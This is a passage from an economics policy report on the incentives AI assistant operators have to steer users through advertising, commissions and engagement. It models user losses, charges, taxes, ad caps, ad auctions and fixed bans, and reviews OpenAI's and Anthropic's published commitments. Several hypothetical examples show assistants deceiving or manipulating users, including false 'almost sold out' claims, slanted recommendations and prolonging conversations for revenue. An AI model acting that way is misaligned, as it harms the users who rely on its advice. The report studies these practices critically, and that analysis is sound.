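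Another is competition. In Butters's model, many sellers offer the same product and send advertisements to people at random. Suppose everyone values a charger at $15, it costs $5 to make, and an advertisement costs $1. A seller charging the full $15 sells only to people who have seen no other advertisement. Competition drives its profit to zero, so its $10 margin times the chance of reaching such a person must equal the $1 cost of the advertisement. That chance is therefore one in ten. An advertisement also creates $10 of value for society if it reaches someone who has seen no other, and none otherwise, so more advertisements are worth sending until only one person in ten remains unreached. The market produces the right amount of advertising in this model because the sellers' incentive to take each other's customers offsets the gains they can't collect. In other models the two effects don't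 cancel, and Bagwell concludes that with several firms we can't tell in advance whether advertising will be excessive.

### What an assistant earns by finding something better

A user might be about to buy a $10 charger that is worth $12 to them. With more searching, the assistant could find another $10 charger that is worth $16 to them, so the user would gain $4 by switching. If both makers pay the operator a $1 commission, it earns the same either way and has no immediate reason to spend 5 cents on the search. An operator funded by subscriptions gains only if the better charger makes the user more likely to renew. So an operator may be under-rewarded for its assistant's good advice, just as the firm in the model is under-rewarded for telling people about a good product.

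This is also a practical objection to limits on persuasive effort. If the user has already settled on the first charger, the assistant has to push a little to change their mind. A crude cap on *A* would discourage that push as well as slanted persuasion.

But the argument is weaker when effort is cheap. Take the operator with the $1 commission from the last section's table, and suppose that every user it wins over gains $3. At 20 cents a unit, the operator stops when 40% of users buy, while 55% would be best for users and operator together. At 0.2 cents a unit, the figures are 59.8% and 59.95%, so even if all the persuasion were helpful, the operator would already be doing nearly all that is worthwhile. Under-supply could therefore be a real problem for an hour of research across dozens of shops, but it does little to justify another sentence of praise for a charger.

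### Exit as a check on the operator

The under-supply argument assumes that the effort helps. If it doesn't, the position relies on users to leave. In Zhang and colleagues' model from the last section, the operator weighs the risk of losing users against revenue now. The advantage of putting an advertisement in an answer is

R·p − β·Φ

In this formula, *R* is what the advertisement earns if the user engages with the answer, and *p* is the chance that they engage instead of turning to an alternative. Φ is how much more the user will be worth later if this answer has no advertisement, and β is the weight the operator puts on the next period compared with this one. The operator shows the advertisement if the total is positive.

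Suppose the advertisement earns 15 cents from each user who engages, 80% of users engage, Φ is 12 cents and β is 0.95. Showing it brings in an average of 12 cents now and costs 11.4 cents in later revenue, so the operator shows it. If a rival improves and only 70% of users engage, the advertisement brings in 10.5 cents, so the operator leaves it out. More generally, the operator shows fewer advertisements to users who strongly dislike them, and fewer overall if it puts more weight on the future.

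The effect of competition depends partly on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that Φ doesn't fall as rivals get better. Φ might fall, because a user who will probably leave soon anyway is worth less to cultivate. If it fell to 10 cents in the example, the later loss would be only 9.5 cents, and the operator would go back to showing the advertisement. Their main model also treats subscription as permanent, so better rivals give the operator no reason to treat existing subscribers better, though an appendix lets subscribers leave.

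Zhang and colleagues also ask when an operator that counted users' benefit along with its own revenue would decide differently. They find that the two decisions agree whenever the revenue advantage of one option, in either direction, is larger than

2U + (2β/(1 − β))·ε

Here *U* is the most that a single answer can matter to a free user. The bound ε is the larger of *U* and the most that counting a subscriber's benefit can add or subtract in one period. They conclude that disagreement can arise only where the operator is already nearly indifferent.

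The threshold depends on β. With β at 0.95, as in the paper's simulations, the fraction equals 38. If *U* and ε are both one cent, the guarantee covers only decisions where one option beats the other by more than 40 cents. By comparison, if one user in twenty clicked on an advertisement that paid $1.72 a click, showing it would earn about 9 cents. Each period in the model is one question, so β should be much closer to 1 for somebody who asks several questions a day. At 0.999, the threshold is $20. The formula gives an upper limit on the threshold, so the two decisions may agree far more often than it guarantees, but it doesn't show that revenue is a good substitute for users' benefit.

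### Competition among biased assistants

A user who can choose among several assistants may do well even if all of them are biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which such a user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant, one whose goals exactly match the user's.

Each provider and the user give a score to every action the user might take in every situation. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' scores, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's score in every case, even if no single provider's scores do. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the providers' goals.

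In one example, a doctor chooses among drugs with the help of several medical assistants. Each assistant scores the drugs by how much they help patients, but gives extra credit to its sponsor's drug. If every drug's maker sponsors one assistant, each drug gets the same extra credit in the average score, so the average ranks the drugs just as the doctor would.

In one version of the model, the user evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best. Suppose no provider can do better by changing its assistant. If the user is worse off than with an aligned assistant, any provider could win the user by making its own assistant behave like the aligned one. No provider gains by doing so, so each must score the present outcome at least as high as the aligned one. The same is then true of the weighted average of their scores. That average is within ε of the user's own score for each outcome,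 so the user is at most 2ε worse off than with an aligned assistant.

Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition might hold. They wrote 100 variants of a prompt for rating films and compared the scores with average human ratings. The best weighted average of the variants' scores had about 71% less squared error than the best single variant. The reduction was about 52% on moral judgments, but a language model also supplied the "human" answers for that test. In small simulated markets with up to six providers, adding a second provider to the first usually made the user significantly better off.

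These tests mostly involve errors that point in different directions, but commercial biases may all point the same way. Suppose three assistants have different sponsors, and each counts the sale of its sponsor's charger as worth an extra $3. Averaging adds $1 to every charger, so the average still ranks the chargers correctly but overvalues each by $1 compared with buying nothing. In the model, ε is then 50 cents and the user could lose up to $1. If each assistant instead earns $3 on any charger, averaging removes none of the bias, and the user could lose up to $3 however many assistants there are. The same problem arises if every operator earns money from longer conversations.

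The model also assumes that users know how each assistant behaves, use it in the best way and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and note that their model gives all users the same goals.

### When leaving doesn't work

Users often don't notice steering, and then they have no reason to leave. A defender of this position can reply that only some people need to notice. A consumer magazine could ask several assistants for chargers and publish the results, much as Collina and colleagues imagine an employer evaluating assistants before signing a contract. This would help, but an assistant can treat each user differently, so a few test conversations might miss how it steers a user whose habits it has learned well.

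Even a user who does notice may stay, because the assistant may hold years of their preferences, files and half-finished projects. Suppose it would take $60 worth of time to set up a rival equally well, and the user expects to need an assistant for two more years. If they make ten purchases a year through their current assistant, the operator can make them lose up to $3 on each before they would be better off switching. The longer they stay, the more history they would lose by leaving. Letting users take their history with them would make switching easier, and somebody who trusts competition could consistently support a rule requiring it.

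Zhang and colleagues' model links a high return rate to answers without advertisements, but users could equally return because moving their files is too much trouble.

A deeper objection, which applies even if every user is free to leave, is that the under-supply result measures people's gain by their demand after the advertising has influenced it. That is more reasonable when advertising informs people than when it only makes them want the product more, as the first section's two kinds of charger buyer showed. In the example with the $12.50 price, consumer surplus was $1.41 per potential customer by the new valuations. By the valuations people held before the advertising, it falls from 83 cents to minus 12 cents, because many buyers now pay more than they originally thought the charger was worth. Exit wouldn't correct this, because buyers who now value the charger more see no reason to leave.

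## The case for correcting the rule for users' losses

In 1978, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman avoided this problem by judging buyers' welfare by a single set of tastes, either those from before the advertising or those from after it. They found that a monopolist whose advertising raises its price advertises too much. This result is the starting point for people who would keep a rule like Dorfman and Steiner's but count the losses it leaves out.

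### Judging advertising by one standard

Suppose a firm that sells *Q* units advertises slightly more, raises its price by ΔP and still sells slightly more than before. Its existing buyers pay QΔP more in total. As Bagwell explains, the new buyers hardly affect the result. By their tastes after the advertising, the product is worth only just more than its price, so they gain very little. By their earlier tastes, it was worth slightly less than its price, so they lose very little. Either way, we multiply a small gain or loss by a small number of people. If profit changes by ΔΠ, the change in welfare is approximately

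ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − QΔP

The firm's profit includes the extra QΔP, but that money only moves from buyers to the firm, so we have to subtract it.

In the first section's example, willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero to $15 across 30 million potential customers, and 10 million of them buy a charger at $10. Suppose more advertising raises everyone's willingness to pay by 1%. The firm's best price rises by 7.5 cents, and it sells about 50,000 more chargers. Existing buyers pay $750,000 more in total. The new buyers together gain about $600 judged by their new tastes, or lose about $4,300 judged by their old ones, so the choice between old and new tastes changes buyers' total loss by less than 1%.

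Before paying for the advertising, the firm earns about $1 million more, with $750,000 coming from existing buyers and $250,000 from extra sales. If the advertising costs $1 million, the firm breaks even, but society has spent $1 million to gain $250,000. A firm at its most profitable level of advertising is in this position, because a little more advertising barely changes its profit (ΔΠ is about zero). Society would be better off if the firm advertised a little less and charged a little less.

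The main reply is that this method ignores gains to existing buyers, who also now value the charger 1% more. That is an average of 12.5 cents each, or $1.25 million in total. If we count it, buyers gain $500,000 despite the higher price, and the firm advertises too little, as in the last section. The disagreement in this example is therefore entirely about whether the $1.25 million is a real benefit. It could be, if advertising gives the charger a prestige that its owners enjoy. But an assistant that describes the same charger more warmly hasn't improved it, so a fixed standard seems more suitable for that kind of steering than for information.

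The result also depends on advertising raising the price, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence that it does. An operator on commission doesn't set the price, so QΔP may be zero. But the new buyers' losses are no longer negligible once a firm has persuaded people a great deal. In the example with the $12.50 price, the last buyer originally valued the charger at about $9.40. Dixit and Norman found that the case that advertising is excessive is even stronger when judged by people's original tastes.

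### A corrected rule for an assistant

User loss, *h*, measures in money how much worse off a user is with the option the assistant steered them to than with the one they would otherwise have chosen. It's negative if the steering left the user better off. The following rule, which includes *h*, is original to this report.

Hold all prices fixed, and suppose the charger's maker runs the assistant. One more unit of persuasive effort leads Q′(A) more users to buy the maker's charger. On each of these sales the maker earns its margin, *m*. If the user would have bought from a rival, the rival loses its own margin, m_r. The user loses *h*. Society therefore gains m − m_r − h per redirected sale, and the best amount of effort satisfies

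(m − m_r − h)·Q′(A) = κ

Multiplying by A/PQ gives the best spending as a share of sales revenue:

κA/PQ = ((m − m_r − h)/P)·ε_A

Counting the rival's lost margin follows Dixit and Norman, who found that the case that advertising is excessive is stronger in markets with several firms than under monopoly, because firms' advertising takes sales from their rivals ("business-stealing").

For the $10 charger with a margin of $5 and an advertising elasticity of 0.1, the rule gives:

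| What the user would otherwise do | m_r | h | Society's gain per sale | Best spending share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the firm's own calculation | – | – | $5 | 5% |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $2 | $3 | 3% |
| Buy a rival's charger | $4 | $2 | −$1 | 0% |

In the second row, the charger is worth $8 to the user, who pays $10 for it. It costs $5 to make, so society is $3 better off even though the user is $2 worse off. In the third row, the rival's charger also sells for $10, but it costs $6 to make and is worth $2 more to the user. Steering the user away from it saves $1 in production but gives them something worth $2 less, so the assistant shouldn't do it at all.

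The second row may seem to favor the firm too much. The rule counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar lost by a user, so it allows persuading people to make purchases that are bad for them as long as the seller gains more than they lose. Someone who thinks a dollar lost by a user should count for more than $2.50 of profit would also set the level in that row at zero.

When persuasion costs almost nothing, the corrected rule is close to a yes-or-no decision that depends on whether the margin is larger than m_r + h. Suppose the maker's assistant faces the response from the earlier table, in which 20% of users would buy the charger anyway and persuasion can win over at most another 40%. At 0.2 cents per unit of effort, the maker stops when 59.96% of users buy. With a user loss of $2 and no rival, the corrected rule would have it stop at 59.93%, so counting the loss makes almost no difference.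 But if the sale replaces one of the rival's, the corrected rule allows no persuasion, and only 20% buy.

The same approach works for engagement, with *h* now measured per minute:

(m − h)·T′(A) = κ

In the earlier example, the operator earned 0.6 cents on each extra minute. Someone who values their time at $6 an hour loses 10 cents on a minute they completely waste. If users lose even 0.6 cents per extra minute on average, the operator should make no effort to prolong the conversation. An operator's income per minute is tiny compared with the value of people's time, so whether it should prolong conversations depends almost entirely on whether the extra minutes help users.

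### A charge for each redirected sale

An authority could get the maker to follow the corrected rule by charging it m_r + h for each redirected sale. The maker would then keep only m − m_r − h per redirected sale, so it would choose the corrected level of persuasion on its own. The charge would be $2 for users who would otherwise buy nothing and $6 for those who would otherwise buy from the rival. Since $6 is more than its margin, the maker would stop persuading the rival's users.

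The authority could put the same charge on every charger sold through the assistant, so it wouldn't have to work out which sales the assistant had redirected. The maker would have the same incentive at the margin, because one more persuaded user would still cost it the same amount. But the maker would pay much more in total, and if it could set its own price, it would probably pass some of the charge on to buyers.

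The right charge also depends on who runs the assistant. Suppose an operator earns a $1 commission on each sale, and the operator and the maker still earn $5 a sale between them. If the user would otherwise buy nothing and loses $2, society gains $3 from the sale while the operator gains $1. By this rule the operator already persuades too little, and charging the operator would make things worse. If the sale instead replaces one of the rival's, society loses $1, and any charge of $1 or more would stop the persuasion.

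The charge should also account for lost trust. A firm that steers users badly may already lose some of them to another assistant, whose operator gains their business. That lost business penalizes the firm but isn't a loss to society, so the charge should be smaller by that amount.

The most important thing the derivation still leaves out is probably prices. If persuasion lets the maker charge more, we also have to subtract Dixit and Norman's QΔP. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares an AI assistant that shows a shopper the two best products with an agent that picks the best one. The agent removes a distortion in how people compare products, but whether shoppers are better off still depends on how firms adjust their prices to it. The corrected rule also leaves out people who find the sales pitch unpleasant and don't buy, damage to trust in other companies' assistants,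 and any free service that the extra revenue pays for.

### Taxing advertising revenue

Taxing advertising would be simpler than charging for each sale. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson propose a tax on revenue from digital advertising but not on subscriptions. They expect AI to give technology and media companies a reason to try much harder to manipulate consumers. According to an MIT Sloan summary, the tax would apply only above $500 million of revenue, to protect new companies, and would fall on revenue rather than profits because companies can too easily hide profits abroad. The tax is meant mainly to change how platforms earn money, and raising funds and reducing the number of advertisements are secondary.

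*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory behind the correction. In its model, a platform mixes entertainment with advertisements that give users some information about whether a product suits them. Sophisticated users interpret the advertisements correctly. Naive users underestimate how often an advertisement makes a bad product look good, so they buy too much. The platform shows naive users many advertisements, and the product's maker raises the price because those users want more of the product. Sophisticated users also lose because they pay the higher price too.

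Competition doesn't reliably prevent excessive advertising. With two platforms and sufficiently informative advertisements, naive users still see too many advertisements because they overrate what they learn from them and so tolerate more. This is another reason to doubt that users will leave an assistant that steers them.

An ideal planner would show naive users fewer advertisements than sophisticated ones, but naive users would choose the plan with more. Since the planner can't tell who is naive, it does best by setting one intermediate level for everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tax on advertising above that level, combined with subsidies to the platform and the product's maker, would achieve this. A large enough flat tax on advertising revenue would also improve welfare, though by less. They don't estimate how large it would need to be.

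The flat tax works in the model because it makes subscriptions more attractive to the platform. It would have much less effect on an assistant that kept its advertising business. When a unit of effort costs 0.2 cents, the operator with a $1 commission persuades until 59.8% of users buy. A 50% tax on commissions would lower that to 59.6%. The tax takes the same fraction of revenue at every level of effort, so if effort were free, the most profitable level wouldn't change. If each unit of effort also cost the operator 5 cents in lost trust, the tax would lower the share more, from about 55% to 50%.

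So the tax has to be high enough to make the operator give up advertising. If a user brings in $10 a year through advertising and could bring in $6 through a subscription, a tax below 40% leaves advertising more profitable, while a higher one makes the operator switch. The tax might also miss commissions on sales, unless the law counted them as advertising revenue.

### Capping advertising

Some users can't or won't pay for a subscription, and advertising may fund their service. Ji, Xu and Feng include this benefit in *Monetizing Intelligence*. In their model, a single platform offers a menu of plans, each with a price, a level of quality and an amount of advertising. Users differ in how much they value quality, and the platform can't observe this directly. Better quality costs more to provide, but it also makes each advertisement more valuable. Advertising makes the service worse, either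 because it slants the answers or because users trust the assistant less and tell it less about themselves.

Without advertising, the platform in this model provides no useful service to the half of users who value quality least. It could profitably sell some of them a cheap plan, but if that plan were good, premium subscribers would be tempted to switch to it. Advertising revenue can make serving these users worthwhile. At least some of the users who see the most advertising are then better off than they would be in a market with only subscriptions.

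Users on every plan with less than the maximum advertising lose, including those on the ad-free premium plan. The middle plans get worse, so the platform can raise the premium price without improving the premium service, because users have a poorer alternative. People who never see advertisements in their assistant may therefore pay more because other users see them.

A cap limits how much advertising any plan may contain. Ji, Xu and Feng work out one case in which full advertising destroys 90% of the quality the platform supplies. The model's formula for quality gives the figures below for the median user, who values quality more than half of users do.

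| Limit on advertising | Quality supplied to the median user | Quality left after advertising | All users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| 78% of the maximum | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.049 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

Under the cap, the platform spends less on the median user but degrades less of the service it provides, so the user gets more than twice as much useful service. Because the cheap plans are better, the platform must also leave premium subscribers more of the value they receive. Users as a group gain about 55% more than with no limit and 18% more than under a ban. If the regulator sets the cap much too low, though, they do worse than under a ban, because the platform stops serving most of the lower half of users while advertising still degrades the plans in the middle.

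This example shows that an intermediate cap can be best for users, but not that it usually is. Its 90% loss of quality is extreme. Whenever the unlimited market leaves some users with no useful service, slightly tightening the cap reduces users' total surplus. A cap also can't increase the platform's profit. A slight tightening raises the sum of profit and users' surplus only if full advertising destroys more than about 96% of quality. In this model, a cap therefore mainly moves value from the platform to its users. The corrected rule weights profit and users' surplus equally, so it would rarely recommend a cap. The model leaves out competition between platforms.

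### Screening out harmful advertisements

A platform could instead decide about each advertisement separately. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, design an auction for advertisements that an assistant writes into its answers. Before each part of an answer, the auction compares the advertisements with ordinary, unsponsored content. An advertisement is eligible only if the advertiser's value for a click, *v*, is at least

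f/q

where *q* is the advertisement's relevance to the question and *f* is the value that the designer assigns to the ordinary content. Less relevant advertisers therefore have to bid more. The payment rules make it best for advertisers to bid what a click is really worth to them.

Han and Dai tested the auction on the question "What can I visit on a trip to Hawaii?" With their choice of *f*, the value of the ordinary content comes to about 1.67 for the first sentence of the answer, which gives these minimum bids:

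| Advertiser | Relevance | Minimum bid | Actual bid | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay (lodging) | 0.67 | 2.50 | 3 | Yes |
| SunWing (flights) | 0.62 | 2.70 | 3 | Yes |
| WanderBite (dining) | 0.61 | 2.74 | 2 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 2.84 | 1 | No |
| NovaSkin (skincare) | 0.49 | 3.41 | 2 | No |

An earlier auction design put an advertisement in each of the answer's three sentences. In one sample, the assistant told the traveller to protect their skin with NovaSkin. The new auction inserted about two advertisements per answer and earned 1.64 on each, compared with 1.13 under the earlier design. Total revenue was therefore roughly the same, and the answers stayed closer to what the assistant would have written without advertising.

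But the auction doesn't screen out advertisements that harm users. It counts the advertiser's value and an assumed value for ordinary content as "welfare", but leaves out what users lose by following the advice. NovaSkin could have become eligible by bidding 3.50, just as the maker of the short-lived charger in the last section could outbid its better rival. Similarity to the original answer is also a weak test of quality here, because replacing a good charger's name with a bad one's probably changes the text very little.

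If the designer knew users' losses, the auction could account for them by adding the average loss per click to each advertiser's minimum bid. If TropicStay's customers lost 0.60 per click on average, its minimum would rise from 2.50 to 3.10, and its bid of 3 would fail. Han and Dai acknowledge that they chose the value of ordinary content in advance, and suggest learning from behaviour how users weigh relevance, informativeness and intrusiveness.

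### What the regulator would have to know

All of these corrections need an estimate of how much users lose, which an audit might provide. *TourMart* (2026) describes a tool for detecting whether AI travel agents steer customers towards options that pay a commission. For each case, the tool compares a message written with the commission in mind with a plain factual one, and uses a fixed formula to score how each affects the traveller's welfare. It also separates the effect into changes in how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems. A regulator could use such a tool to compare assistants consistently. But it would measure users' losses reliably only if the formula matched what travellers care about, and finding that the messages differ would not show that it does.

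Some errors in estimating the loss matter far more than others. Consider again the maker with the $5 margin and effort at 0.2 cents a unit. If users would otherwise buy nothing and the regulator estimates a loss of $1 when it is really $2, the error changes the share of users who buy by only about 0.02 percentage points. The error matters much more if users would otherwise buy the rival's charger and the regulator estimates a loss of 50 cents. It then sets the charge at $4.50, which leaves the maker a margin of 50 cents, and the assistant persuades nearly everyone it can when it should persuade no one. Users lose an average of 79 cents each, counting those who weren't persuaded, and society loses about 40 cents per user.

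The loss also varies between users. Suppose half of the people an assistant persuades gain $2 and the other half lose $6, and none would have bought from a rival. The average loss is $2, so the maker pays $2 a sale and continues to persuade both groups. Persuading only the first group would be better, since each sale to the second costs society $1. The assistant may know enough about its users to tell the groups apart, but the regulator probably doesn't. If the people who lose are also the easiest to persuade, like the naive users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the maker has a reason to focus on them.

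A cap on visible advertisements has a different weakness because the operator can move its effort into the answers. In the example with the $1 commission, the most profitable effort was 5.3 units per user. Suppose a regulator allows only one unit of visible advertising, and slanting the answers costs the same and works equally well. The operator moves the other 4.3 units into its answers and sells as many chargers as before. Users may be worse off, because they could see the advertisements and discount them. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites research finding that people can fail to notice sponsored recommendations inside a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot discloses them.

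Transparency rules have a related problem. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) study a platform that earns more from one of two products and decides which one a shopper sees first. If shoppers understand how the platform orders the products, they can infer something from the order about which one suits them. This helps shoppers who start out moderately optimistic about the more profitable product, though it can harm those who start out more doubtful. But if the platform can also make recommendations, and the transparency rule covers those, the platform puts the information into the recommendations and always shows the more profitable product first. Shoppers then do no better than they would without transparency.

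Limiting the number of advertisements also leaves the platform free to make each one more persuasive. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a platform that can choose how misleading its advertisements are to naive users always chooses the maximum. A charge per sale avoids both problems, because the firm pays it whether an advertisement, a slanted answer or a reminder led to the purchase. But to collect it, the authority would also have to identify purchases made in ordinary shops because of an assistant's recommendation.

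## The case for fixed limits instead of an optimum

Suppose an assistant falsely tells a user that a $10 charger is almost sold out. The user hurries to buy it and finds it is worth $14 to them. They would otherwise have bought nothing, so the lie leaves them $4 better off, and *h* is minus $4. With a $5 margin and an advertising elasticity of 0.1, the corrected rule puts the best spending on such lies at 9% of sales revenue. A maker that cared only about profit would spend 5%, so following the corrected rule would mean more lying than maximizing profit would.

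People who favour fixed limits would say that better estimates of *h* can't fix this. They think some kinds of influence are wrong however large the return, so there is no best amount to calculate. Several arguments lead to this view, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

### Persuasive effort mixes different things

Persuasive effort, *A*, adds together information, argument, flattery and deception, so even a perfect measurement of *A* wouldn't show how much of it was deception.

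In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle offers one way to separate them. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and emotions should draw attention to what matters. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these standards, as the manipulator understands them. "Your phone could die when you need it" is a fair warning to somebody leaving on a three-day hike, but it is manipulative if the assistant says it to frighten somebody who never leaves their desk. The same words might have the same effect on sales in both cases.

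In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An assistant might save an accurate warning for late at night, when it has inferred that the user is tired and likely to give in. That is manipulation on their account if the user doesn't know the timing was deliberate, while Noggle's account might allow it. The false claim about stock is manipulation on both accounts. Users also can't punish hidden influence by leaving, because they don't know about it.

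Noggle's definition is awkward to apply to software because it depends on what the manipulator intends. If a company rewards a model for sales during training, the model may learn to exaggerate even if nobody at the company intended it. A usable limit probably has to cover effects as well as intentions.

A limit on the amount of persuasion also works quite differently from a limit on the kind. Suppose that 20% of users would pick the sponsored charger unprompted. With *x* truthful moves and *y* deceptive moves per user, the share who buy it is

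0.2 + 0.2·(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.2·(1 − e^(−y))

So truthful moves can win over at most another 20% of users, and deceptive moves a different 20%. The operator earns a $1 commission, and each move costs 0.2 cents.

| Rule | Truthful moves per user | Deceptive moves per user | Users won by truth | Users won by deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.6 | 4.6 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| At most 4.6 moves in total | 2.3 | 2.3 | 18% | 18% |
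| No deceptive moves | 4.6 | 0 | 19.8% | 0% |

Halving the total number of persuasive moves halves the truthful ones along with the lies, yet deception still wins nearly as many users as before, because the first few lies win most of them. Banning deception removes all of its effect and leaves the truthful moves alone. If both kinds of move worked equally well on the same people, the ban wouldn't reduce the operator's sales, because the operator could replace every lie with something true.

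### What an adviser owes

Unlike someone who sees an advertisement, someone who asks an assistant which charger to buy has asked for a recommendation, often after telling it about their phone, budget and plans. Doctors, lawyers and trustees owe special duties to people who rely on them in this way. Jack Balkin, a law professor, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe similar duties to the users whose personal information they hold. An assistant that gives personal advice seems a natural candidate for such duties.

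An adviser with such a duty should ignore the commission when giving advice, but the corrected rule would let the adviser recommend a purchase that costs the client $2 if the seller gains $5.

Britain has applied a fixed limit of this kind to financial advice. Since the end of 2012, its regulator has barred advisers from taking commission from the companies whose retail investments they recommend. If a regulator did the same for assistants, *m* would be zero for every product an assistant recommended, so the most profitable amount of selling effort would also be zero. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate an elasticity or a user loss. But somebody still has to pay for the advice. British savers now pay advisers openly, and people with small savings may decide that advice isn't worth the fee. A ban on commissions for assistants would remove money that could support a free service.

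In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that duties of loyalty suit companies that depend on advertising, because the directors of such a company already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. If they are right, a rule about how an assistant may earn money would do more good than a general duty of loyalty.

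The duty also depends on what the user thinks they are talking to. A customer expects a shop's sales agent to favour the shop. Users reach OpenAI's Sponsored Agents through an advertisement, so they have some warning, but a person who moves from ChatGPT's own answer to a sponsored conversation about the same charger may lose track of which one is meant to be impartial.

### Autonomy as a constraint

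The corrected rule lets a large enough gain outweigh any harm to users. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats people's rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, a company may not bypass someone's judgment, however much money it makes by doing so and even if that person ends up better off. The false claim about stock is therefore wrong even though it leaves the user $4 ahead.

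In their policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) make a related argument about online services in general. They say that manipulative and addictive design can systematically undermine users' autonomy and well-being, and that it is a predictable result of business models built on engagement. They want the European Union to blacklist the unacceptable practices.

A ban on deceptive moves covers every product without adjustment. An economist might reply that a ban is only a very high price, since a regulator could get the same result by charging firms enough for each deceptive move, but that charge would have to be different for every product. In the earlier example, a cost of 40 cents per unit of effort was enough to stop an operator that earns $1 on a charger. If the operator earned $300 on an insurance policy, the charge would have to be $120.

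In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which someone pays to do something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. He argued that lawmakers should prefer sanctions when they can tell which behaviour is acceptable but can't accurately measure the harm from the rest. The false claim about stock fits this description, because the maker can check its warehouse to see whether the claim is true, but it is hard to measure how much each user lost by hurrying. So even someone who thinks autonomy has a price might favour a ban for practical reasons.

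Absolute limits produce some uncomfortable cases. Suppose an assistant could stop a drunk user from driving by exaggerating how many police are on the road. Many people would want it to exaggerate. A defender of fixed limits can allow exceptions for emergencies while holding that commercial gain never justifies one. This weaker position is much easier to defend, and it is enough to rule out an optimal amount of deception in selling chargers.

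### What developers have promised

Some developers have already published limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes a principle called answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." This is a fixed limit because no advertiser can get a better mention in an answer by bidding more. The same list includes the promise "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue", which can't be a fixed limit if OpenAI intends to sell any ads that make the service even slightly worse. In practice, the company balances trust and experience against revenue. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users who turn off ads lose some of their messages and tools such as image generation.

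OpenAI has built its advertising system to match the promise about answers. According to EconoTimes, the system turns the conversation into search queries to find advertisements that might fit, while a language model reads the chat and suggests others. Further checks remove unsuitable advertisements before the auction. A different model then writes a neutral introduction to each advertisement. The system runs on services, models and code that are separate from those that write the answer. By default, ChatGPT can't see the advertisement under its reply, though a user can share it with ChatGPT and ask about it.

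Information from the conversation can therefore inform the advertisements, but the advertisements aren't supposed to affect the conversation. This removes the most direct way to slant an answer towards a sponsor. OpenAI still has an interest in what people talk about, since a conversation about chargers is easier to sell to advertisers than one about grief. It also excludes advertisements from conversations on sensitive topics such as personal health and politics, and from accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

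Within these limits, OpenAI lets advertisers' bids influence which advertisement a user sees, but not what the answer recommends. When it began testing advertisements, it said it would show the most relevant one first if several advertisers were eligible. Its help page now lists bids among the factors that determine which advertisement appears.

The separation applies when ChatGPT writes an answer, but a company could also change a model's advice during training, so the rules for the model matter too. OpenAI sets these out in its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counted psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. It also told the assistant not to adopt revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal. In an October 2025 revision, OpenAI addressed engagement more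 directly by asking the assistant to support users' ties to other people and not encourage emotional reliance on itself.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has gone further on advertising. In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), it announced that Claude would stay free of advertisements and that advertisers wouldn't influence its answers. One reason it gave was that advertising rewards a company for keeping people in conversation, while the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing this policy and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

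Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it talks about, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. The constitution also offers a test: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. The ban isn't absolute in form, though. The constitution has a short list of hard constraints, mostly about catastrophic harm, and honesty isn't on it, although it comes close to being a hard constraint.

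Outsiders can check only some of these promises. Anyone can see whether an advertisement has a label, whether it sits apart from the answer and whether one appears in a paid account. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans, so researchers can study this part without OpenAI's permission. But outsiders can't inspect the code to confirm that the two systems are separate, or find out whether anybody at OpenAI uses time spent as a target. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users also can't audit whether OpenAI has subtly tweaked the answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning process.

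Researchers could test the answers statistically, for example by comparing how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising. They would need roughly 300 conversations in each period to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, but about 26,000 to detect a rise from 20% to 21%. A small slant would be hard to find, but with a billion users it would still be worth a lot of money.

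### What the law forbids

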